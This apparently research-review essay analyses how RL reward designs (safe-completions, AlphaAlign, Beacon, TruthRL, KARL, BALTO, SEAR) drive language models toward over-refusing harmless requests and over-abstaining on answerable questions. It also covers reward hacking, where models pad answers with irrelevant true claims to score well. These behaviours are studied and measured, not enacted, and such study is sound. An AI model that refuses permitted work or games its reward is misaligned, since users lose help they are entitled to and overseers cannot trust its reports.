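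In the simple model of a training run, the average reward becomes $a(1-q)$, so training raises $a$ while it lowers $q$. Starting from the same point, the three set-ups reach a harm rate of 1% in very different states:

| Reward | How often the model helps | Share of its answers with the unsafe sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only, exact credit | 10% | 10% |
| Safety only, penalty confined to the unsafe sentence | 50% | 2% |
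| Safety × helpfulness, exact credit | 99% | 1% |

More generally, training favours refusing whenever the average refusal outscores the average attempt to help. If a safe, helpful answer scores 1, an unsafe one 0 and a refusal $\rho$, this happens when

$$q > 1 - \rho$$

With a safety-only reward, a refusal scores $\rho = 1$, so any risk of failure gives refusing a higher expected reward than helping. If a refusal scores 0.4, refusing has the higher expected reward only when more than 60% of attempts to help fail. A finer-grained reward may reduce the failure rate $q$ faster, but it doesn't change this threshold.

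Averaging the loss over the tokens in each sequence gives each token of a short refusal more weight than a token of a longer response. As a result, the model learns to refuse more quickly when the reward measures only safety, and it also unlearns refusing more quickly once refusals receive low rewards.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI used a product of this kind in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

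$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Both scores cover the whole final response. Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 had learned instead to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording: o3 answered one question about igniting fireworks remotely and refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

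A refusal can score above 0 for helpfulness if it includes an explanation or safe alternatives. If each refusal in the locksmith example scored 0.4, its advantage would be −0.14, compared with +1.54 for the safe answer and −1.26 for the unsafe one. This partial credit matters most on harmful requests. If every refusal scored 0, a group of refusals and unsafe answers would contain only zeros, and the model would learn nothing from it.

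Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
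| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In automatic grading on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and by 10 on malicious ones. Its remaining failures were milder. Of its unsafe responses about dangerous biology, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

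This is weaker evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, while the gains on benign and dual-use requests were small. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better refusals rather than fewer mistaken ones. Yuan and colleagues also report average helpfulness, not a refusal rate on harmless prompts. Safe-completion training also changed the sample answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

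### Penalizing refusals of harmless prompts

A more direct method labels each training prompt as harmful or harmless and rewards refusals only on the harmful ones. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus for refusing a harmful prompt and an equal penalty for refusing a harmless one. It also gives an extra reward to answers to harmless prompts that are more helpful than average. It trains the model with PPO, assigning the total reward to the last token.

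| Model | Successful attacks (WildGuardTest), before | After | Harmless prompts refused (CoCoNot), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.6% | 6.4% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.1% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 6.9% |

A single score reduced both harm and over-refusal on the two smaller models. On the larger one, over-refusal nearly doubled, though from a low level. The safety part of this reward only checks the answer for stock refusal phrases. The unsafe sentence in the locksmith example would therefore not lower the reward, so the method relies on harmless prompts rarely producing harmful answers.

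Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, do score the content of the answers. Their method, Beacon, uses the safety score $s$ alone on harmful prompts. On harmless ones the reward is

$$\min\big(s,\ (s+u+o)/3\big)$$

where $u$ is a score for usefulness and $o$ one for honesty. Taking the lower value stops a safe but useless response from getting full marks. A separate KL penalty, applied only on harmless prompts, holds the model close to how it behaved before safety training.

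Their results for ordinary GRPO are as informative as those for Beacon:

| Model | Harmful (HarmBench): before | GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal (XSTest): before | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 32.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 57.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 52.3% | 18.8% | 20.9% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

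With ordinary GRPO, over-refusal ranged from 0.8% to 25.6% across models, even though all were trained with whole-response scores. It rose most on the models whose harmful outputs fell most, so comparing over-refusal rates can mislead if one method reduced harm less. Beacon also used whole-response scores, but it nearly eliminated over-refusal on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with almost the same HarmBench rate as GRPO.

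In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, over-refusal was 14.4% with neither the special reward nor the KL penalty on harmless prompts, 7.8% with only the KL penalty, 6.6% with only the reward and 1.2% with both. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the results table gives the version with neither an average safety error of 2.36%. If that average includes over-refusal, as it does elsewhere in the paper, it must be at least 3.6%, since 14.4% on one of four benchmarks adds that much by itself.

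*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up several scores for each response. On harmful prompts, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards fine-grained, but they are fine-grained only in what they assess, because GRPO receives a single total for each response.

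Training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way raised its average safety score from 51.7% to 99.0%, but average over-refusal on three benchmarks rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts, with rewards for recognising that they were harmless and answering them well, reduced over-refusal to 22.3% and the safety score to 96.1%. The first version already rewarded usefulness, so a usefulness reward does little to reduce over-refusal if it applies only to requests that the model should refuse. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where refusing lowers the reward, seems to be what matters. The experiment added the prompts and their rewards together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

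Wang and colleagues report the largest improvement relative to the starting level. Their models can look up safety rules with a tool, and the reward on harmless prompts that look sensitive is 0.5 for a safe response plus 1 for complying. On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning cut average over-refusal from 16.3% to 6.0% and raised safety from 96.0% to 98.9%. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward reached an over-refusal rate of 4.4%. The original model had refused 6.0% of the harmless prompts, but its safety score was 65.7%.

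Some of that gain may be specific to the test. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, and refusals fell furthest on OR-Bench's hard subset, from 47.2% to 6.0%. They fell less on XSTest, from 13.6% to 7.6%, which is still above the original model's 3.2%. In addition, the same model, Qwen3Guard, supplied the main training scores and judged the results.

These formulas encourage different behavior. The next table applies four of them to the locksmith example, assuming that a refusal is safe and honest but useless.

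| Reward on harmless prompts | Each refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Total for the two helpful openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.15 |
| Safety × helpfulness | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Beacon's minimum | +0.23 | +1.15 | −1.61 | −0.46 |
| Safety plus compliance | −0.90 | +1.51 | +0.30 | +1.81 |

Beacon's formula still favours refusing in this group, because a useless refusal gets two thirds of the maximum score. The sum used by Wang and colleagues instead gives an unsafe answer to a harmless prompt a score of 1, twice that of a refusal, so training reinforces the unsafe answer. Multiplying the scores avoids both problems here if the judges are right.

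Over-refusal can also be hard to undo. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed outcomes, and Chen and colleagues calculate how often these occur. With $G$ responses that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The formula for harmful prompts that the model almost always answers unsafely also applies to harmless prompts that it almost always refuses. If the model gives a helpful answer only 2% of the time, a group of eight responses contains at least one helpful answer 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, every response scores 0, so a helpfulness term can't reduce refusals until the model happens to produce a helpful answer. It is better to include harmless prompts from the start than to add them after the model has learned to refuse.

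### Over-refusal without a reward

Models also learn to over-refuse when trained without a reward. Chen and colleagues' DirectRefusal baseline trains a model to imitate refusals of harmful requests. On their four models, it raised over-refusal on XSTest from at most 1.2% to between 32% and 50%. The model over-refuses because it sees too few examples of when to help, not because the signal is coarse, since imitation gives every token its own target. Beacon's imitation of safe reference answers raised over-refusal less, from 10.2% to 14.4% on Qwen3-8B, before the special reward and KL penalty brought it down.

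Changing a model's instructions can increase over-refusal even without training. Wang and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen3-4B's system prompt, telling it not to answer questions that violate regulations. The model's safety score rose from 65.7% to 77.9%, and its over-refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 12.5%.

These results suggest that most over-refusal comes from the training objective and the choice of training prompts. Researchers have cut over-refusal by half or more while still giving each response a single score, and they have also produced it by training without any reward. Adding a helpfulness term does not reliably prevent it. When Lee and colleagues added one to Jev's safety scores, refusals of safe prompts were erratic.

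Granularity probably also affects over-refusal, but less, and mainly when the reward covers only safety, as it did when Zhou and colleagues trained on safety preferences with no separate reward for helpfulness. None of these experiments varied both the granularity of the reward and whether it penalized refusing harmless requests, so it is unclear whether finer scores still reduce over-refusal once such refusals are penalized.

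### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would train four versions of one model, crossing two kinds of reward content with two granularities. The explanations disagree about two of the four:

| Reward | If granularity is the cause | If the missing helpfulness term is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only, one score | High over-refusal | High over-refusal |
| Safety only, sentence scores | Low | High |
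| Safety × helpfulness, one score | High | Low |
| Safety × helpfulness, sentence scores | Low | Low |

If granularity mainly affects speed, sentence scores would reduce over-refusal under the safety-only reward but change it little under the product.

The sentence scores should come from the same judge as the single score and add up to the same total. One way to do this is to train the judge on partial text and score each sentence by how much adding it changes the judge's score. All four versions need the same KL weight, averaging rule and prompts, including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A fifth version could divide the safety-only score among the sentences at random. If it over-refused as little as the version with real sentence scores, the benefit would come from more frequent rewards, not from penalizing the right sentence.

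The comparison should use checkpoints with equal rates of harmful output, since over-refusal tends to rise as that rate falls. It also needs a large set of harmless prompts. At an over-refusal rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 0.9 on the roughly 1,000 hard prompts in OR-Bench. Results also vary between training runs. In the Jev experiments, two runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 44 points, so each version would need several runs.

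## False statements and over-abstention

False statements are the other kind of output that developers train against, and "I don't know" takes the place of the refusal. A short factual question has three possible outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. As with refusals, the reward favours abstaining whenever an abstention outscores the average attempt to answer. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $\rho$, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering when

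$$p > \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

### Why a right/wrong reward drives out "I don't know"

A reward that scores abstentions the same as wrong answers sets $\rho$ to −1. The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Setting $\rho$ to 0 raises the threshold to 50%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO under both rewards. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the right/wrong reward gives each −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, which become advantages of +1 and −1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, where the model could consult retrieved documents.

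| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Right/wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right/wrong version also gives a rough measure of over-abstention, because it shows how many questions the model could have got right. The three-valued version's share of right answers was 3.7 percentage points lower on CRAG and 7.8 points lower on average over four benchmarks. Some of those lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, so true over-abstention is probably lower than these differences. The average share of wrong answers also fell, from 47.7% to 18.8%.

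Changing $\rho$ moved Llama's behaviour gradually. With −0.5, 0 and +0.5, it abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the CRAG questions. Smaller models can react much more sharply. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the same number for two models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know":

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
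|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The top row makes sense, since a random pick among four options is right 25% of the time. The two models differ in the rows below. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Answering every question therefore loses points for Granite once the threshold reaches 50%, but still gains a few for Qwen at 65%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

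An abstention reward also has no effect if the model never abstains, because GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards.

### Groups with no right answer

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced runaway abstention to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the mixed groups that affect abstention. If six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain, the three-valued rewards (−1 for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention) average −0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

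GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so when a group contains only false answers (scored −1) and abstentions (scored 0), the size of the bonus for abstaining does not affect the advantages. They would be the same if abstaining scored −0.99.

Now replace one of the six wrong answers with a right one:

| Response | No right answer, three-valued reward | One right answer, three-valued reward | One right answer, KARL |
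|---|---|---|---|
| Right | – | +2.12 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| Abstention | +1.73 | +0.71 | −0.38 |

The three-valued reward still reinforces abstention here, even though the model has just shown that it can answer the question. The reward discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In Gao and colleagues' runs with batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question, which left no differences in reward to learn from.

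KARL scores an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer produce no update. In the second stage, every question uses the group-dependent reward. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries.

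| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right/wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The three-valued reward produced fewer right answers than the right/wrong reward. KARL recovered about a third of that loss but gave more wrong answers. The difference was larger on biomedical questions outside the training data, where right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0% with the three-valued reward but rose slightly, to 57.7%, with KARL. The mixture of rewards in the first stage also matters. When every question in that stage used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore it.

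KARL's weak point is its test for whether the model knows the answer. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. If it does, KARL penalizes it for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

### Abstention collapse

The KL penalty ought to stop a model from sliding into silence, since the reference model answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may fail. Let $v$ be the log-odds that the model answers, $v_0$ the same quantity in the reference model, $\lambda$ the penalty for a wrong answer and $q$ the chance of being right. Abstaining scores 0. The gradient for $v$ is

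$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the average score from answering, and the last is the pull of the KL penalty towards the reference model. The factor $\sigma'(v)$, the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining, multiplies all of them. It falls from 0.25 when the two are equally likely to about 0.001 when the model answers once in a thousand times, so the pull back towards the reference model weakens as the model abstains more often.

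If each question had its own $v$, this would do little damage, because the model would learn to answer where $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and to abstain elsewhere. But questions share weights, so when answering everything gives a negative average reward, training on the hard questions can lower the probability of answering the easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

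Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had not forgotten most of the answers. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

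They built the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so the speed of collapse may not carry over to ordinary training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced KnowRL, whose correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training also collapsed into refusals.

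The condition about average score also helps explain why the three-valued reward worked for Wei and colleagues but not for Gao and colleagues. Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents, but fewer on NaturalQuestions. The condition doesn't explain every case, and Che and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for collapse. When tested on CRAG without documents, Qwen2.5 7B began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, yet it still answered about a third of the questions after TruthRL.

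Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not have the intended effect under GRPO. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong. The wrong response's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but once answers are rare, GRPO trains it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

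Their repair takes abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. After training, developers show only the answers whose confidence exceeds their chosen threshold.

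The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be above 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79, but it could earn 1 by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence. With $\alpha$ at 2, the first strategy earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, this training raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unknown whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

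Each of these rewards gives one score to a whole response. They differ in how they score abstaining, and that difference alone moved models from never abstaining to always abstaining.

### One verdict on a long answer

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and a single right/wrong verdict on it looks wasteful. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, nevertheless got good results from one. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward works as follows:

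1. Before training, they search the web for each prompt, using a reference response as the query, and store up to ten pages.
2. When the policy writes a response, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. A 32-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt, the response and the passages together and looks for contradictions. The response scores 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.

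The verifier checks the response as a whole, which makes scoring two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately. It does not flag a false statement if none of the passages mentions the statement's subject.

Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare this reward with two others under GRPO, and with two methods that learn from a fixed set of responses. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false in long answers, and the share of questions that the model gets wrong in short ones. AlpacaEval measures general quality.

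| Training | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Imitation of the most factual response | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| General quality score, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

VeriScore is the serious competitor. It extracts the claims from a response and checks each against retrieved text. The version of this reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows what happens to the verdicts. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the response earns

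$$\frac{F}{T+1} + a\log(1+F) + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The claims disappear into one number, and the general quality score is also a single number. None of the baselines therefore credited the parts of a response separately, and the experiment compares rewards that differ in content and resolution, with granularity fixed.

On long answers, the binary reward's lead over VeriScore was only 3.1 points, though it was 9.2 on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its larger benefit was that it preserved correct claims and answer quality. It shortened biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. General answers also became shorter without losing more often in comparisons. The model trained on VeriScore drifted towards safe generalities and true but irrelevant facts, both of which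 raise the share of supported claims.

Amatya and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on this kind of reward. The reward score rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the biographies contained such claims. On a common benchmark, none of the five factuality methods they reproduced did substantially better than the untrained model. They did not test the binary reward, TruthRL or KARL, and they trained some of the methods for much less time than in the original papers.

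A pass/fail score alone is not enough to preserve general quality. Quality still fell when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cut-off at half the claims, and it also fell when their own verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass/fail verdict. The benefit seems to come from combining a strict standard with a reading of the whole response.

The binary reward gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer, so by the reasoning above it should favour abstaining whenever there is any risk of error. The KL penalty and the starting model have to limit this tendency. In one test with the penalty at a third of its normal strength, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. In the main experiment, over-abstention was modest. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of questions and got 18.0%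 right. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, so abstaining lowered its accuracy by at most 2.6 points. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the gap was 4.6 points. Both gaps include lucky guesses.

### Probes that check one claim at a time

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses probes on a model's internal state to locate doubtful claims and trains the model to deal with each claim separately. The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the probes' training data using web search.

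1. One probe marks the stretches of a response that make a checkable claim, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the policy opens a separate text, where it chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable passage.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Training multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.

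The scoring probes read the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model. The policy therefore cannot inflate its score by changing its own internal state, although it could still do so through its wording.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That figure includes the probes running alongside the model after training, and the best of 32 attempts at each intervention. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts:

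| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections makes the model more careful in the rest of the response | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

Most of the effect depends on inserting corrections while the model writes. Without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same monitoring and insertion did about as well as the trained model without insertion, which made 31% fewer false claims. The probes caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the rest badly.

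The model did not become noticeably more cautious. It made 63.4 claims per response without insertion, against 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its responses 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also labeled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so any systematic errors in its judgments would go unnoticed.

The strongest argument for probes is their low price. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,818 in computing, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

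These results do not conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. The binary reward beat other scores for whole responses, but nobody tested it against separate credit for each claim. Prasad and colleagues trained no version with a whole-response reward. Their method also divides the task more than the credit, since each intervention is a short text about one claim and receives one score. Chen and colleagues teach the model to leave doubtful claims out, while Prasad and colleagues teach it to make them and then retract them.

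### Claim-level credit with the same verifier

In June 2026, *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared reward designs by training models to answer from supplied documents, with the same verifier throughout. The verifier extracts the claims in a response and checks each against the documents. Two versions used GRPO with a single score for the whole response based on the verifier's verdicts, either pass/fail or the share of claims that were correct.

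BALTO uses the verdicts to credit tokens. For each false claim, the verifier also picks out the words at fault, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue. If $N^-$ tokens are at fault and $N^+$ tokens belong to true claims, the advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a token at fault} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a true claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

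If 4 tokens are at fault and 80 are in true claims, each of the 80 gets +0.05, so the total reward equals the total penalty. A response without false claims produces no update, which removes the incentive to pad responses with safe facts.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks, RAGTruth (general) and FinLLM-Eval (financial). A response is faithful if it contains no false claims, and informative if it keeps enough of the content of the original model's response. FSPO, from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), starts with one advantage for the whole response and adjusts it for each token according to whether the sentence containing that token is factual.

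| Credit | RAGTruth: faithful | Informative | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| Whole response, pass/fail | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Whole response, share of correct claims | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

BALTO was the most faithful in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but its lead over the graded whole-response score was modest. It gained 0.8 points in faithfulness and 6.8 in information on FinLLM-Eval, while on RAGTruth it gained 6.4 in faithfulness but lost 2.7 in information. A separate judge usually preferred its responses, with one exception on the smaller model.

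In ablations on FinLLM-Eval, Li and colleagues applied the penalty at the claim level, to every token of a false claim instead of only the wrong words. Faithfulness fell to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8%, both lower than with a graded response-level reward from the same verifier. When they penalized only the wrong words but gave no credit for true claims, the figures were only 78.2% and 36.1%. When they gave every token in a true claim a fixed reward of +1, the responses were informative, but only 49.6% were faithful.

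Labeling errors also reduce faithfulness, and false positives reduce it more than misses do. Hiding 20% of the faulty tokens from training lowered faithfulness to 87.5%, while wrongly marking 20% of the correct tokens as faulty lowered it to 76.5%.

On this model, the share of correct claims also worked better than pass/fail, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found with VeriScore. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) likewise reports better results from a graded reward than from a pass/fail one. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues failed a response only if a passage contradicted it, whereas Li and colleagues also counted claims that the documents did not support. Under that stricter standard, 94.7% of the groups in their financial data contained at least one failed response, and a pass/fail score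 cannot distinguish a response with one bad figure from a response with ten.

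## Separate rewards for reasoning, answers and agent steps

A single standard can apply to every sentence and claim in an answer because they all serve the same purpose, but many current outputs combine parts with different purposes. A reasoning model writes a private trace before the answer the user reads, and an agent also calls tools that can delete files or send money. A dangerous instruction does harm in an answer but may do none in a trace nobody sees. If an agent carries it out through a tool call, the damage may be impossible to undo.

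A single score must apply one standard to reasoning, answers and agent steps. Safe-completions training and GuardPO both score only the final part of the output. If each part gets its own score, the scores may conflict.

### SEAR: harmful reasoning, safe answer

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) is the clearest test of scoring reasoning and answers separately. Its method, SEAR, rewards a model for exploring an unsafe reading of a request in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe answer afterwards. Kim and Kumar hope that a model that can think through the unsafe reading without acting on it will have less need to refuse ambiguous requests.

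They start from the premise that safety reasoning often only justifies a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to as well. This is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts were plainly harmful and a quick decision to refuse them was correct.

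On a harmful prompt, let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The two rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(\max M(z),\ 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - \max M(y)$$

where $M$ is a list of harm scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, one for each category of harm. The cap of 0.3 limits how much harmful reasoning can earn. Harmless prompts make up half the training data, and there the whole output gets one score for helpfulness, which also counts against refusals.

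Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt, and tried three ways of applying the rewards to harmful prompts:

1. They added the two rewards and applied the sum to every token.
2. They used the same sum but skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score.
3. They applied each reward only to its own segment, computing the group mean and standard deviation separately for reasoning and answers. They again skipped responses from which the answer had nothing left to learn, meaning those with an answer advantage of zero.

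A made-up group of two responses shows what goes wrong with a sum.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reward | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Answer reward | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of every token, using the sum | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage of reasoning tokens, separately | +1 | −1 |
| Advantage of answer tokens, separately | −1 | +1 |

The first variant failed because safe answers are much easier to learn than harmful reasoning. Once both answers score 0.99, the summed rewards differ only because of the reasoning, and GRPO magnifies even a small difference. In the experiment, the reasoning kept growing more harmful long after the answers had become safe. The harmful reasoning also spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

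Skipping the safest answers caused the opposite failure, in which the reasoning became less harmful as training went on. The remaining responses look like A and B in the table. Harmful reasoning usually comes with a harmful answer, and the answer reward has a wider range than the capped reasoning reward, so B gets the higher total reward. Training then reinforces B's less harmful reasoning along with its safe answer.

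With separate rewards, the reasoning became more harmful without running away, and the answers stayed safe. Kim and Kumar put this down to more precise credit, but their change does two things. For the answer tokens it only removes noise, since the reasoning is already fixed when the answer begins. For the reasoning tokens it changes the goal. The expected gradient of the summed reward at those tokens is

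$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_h(z) + \bar r_s(z)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\bar r_s(z)$ is the average safety of the answers that follow reasoning $z$. Separate rewards drop $\bar r_s(z)$, so training no longer discourages reasoning for leading to an unsafe answer. The reasoning and the answer become two players with different aims, which is how Kim and Kumar themselves describe the idea. The filter may also deserve some of the credit for stability, since it stops updates on responses whose answers have nothing left to learn. None of the three variants used separate rewards without it.

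They then compared the finished models. The first column of results combines how well a model resists two automated attacks on HarmBench prompts with how often it answers harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, a test set on national security topics. The other columns show how safe the model's answer is after it continues several sentences of harmful reasoning written by another model.

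| Reward | Safety and compliance | Answer safety on ClearHarm | Answer safety on Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both, summed over all tokens | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
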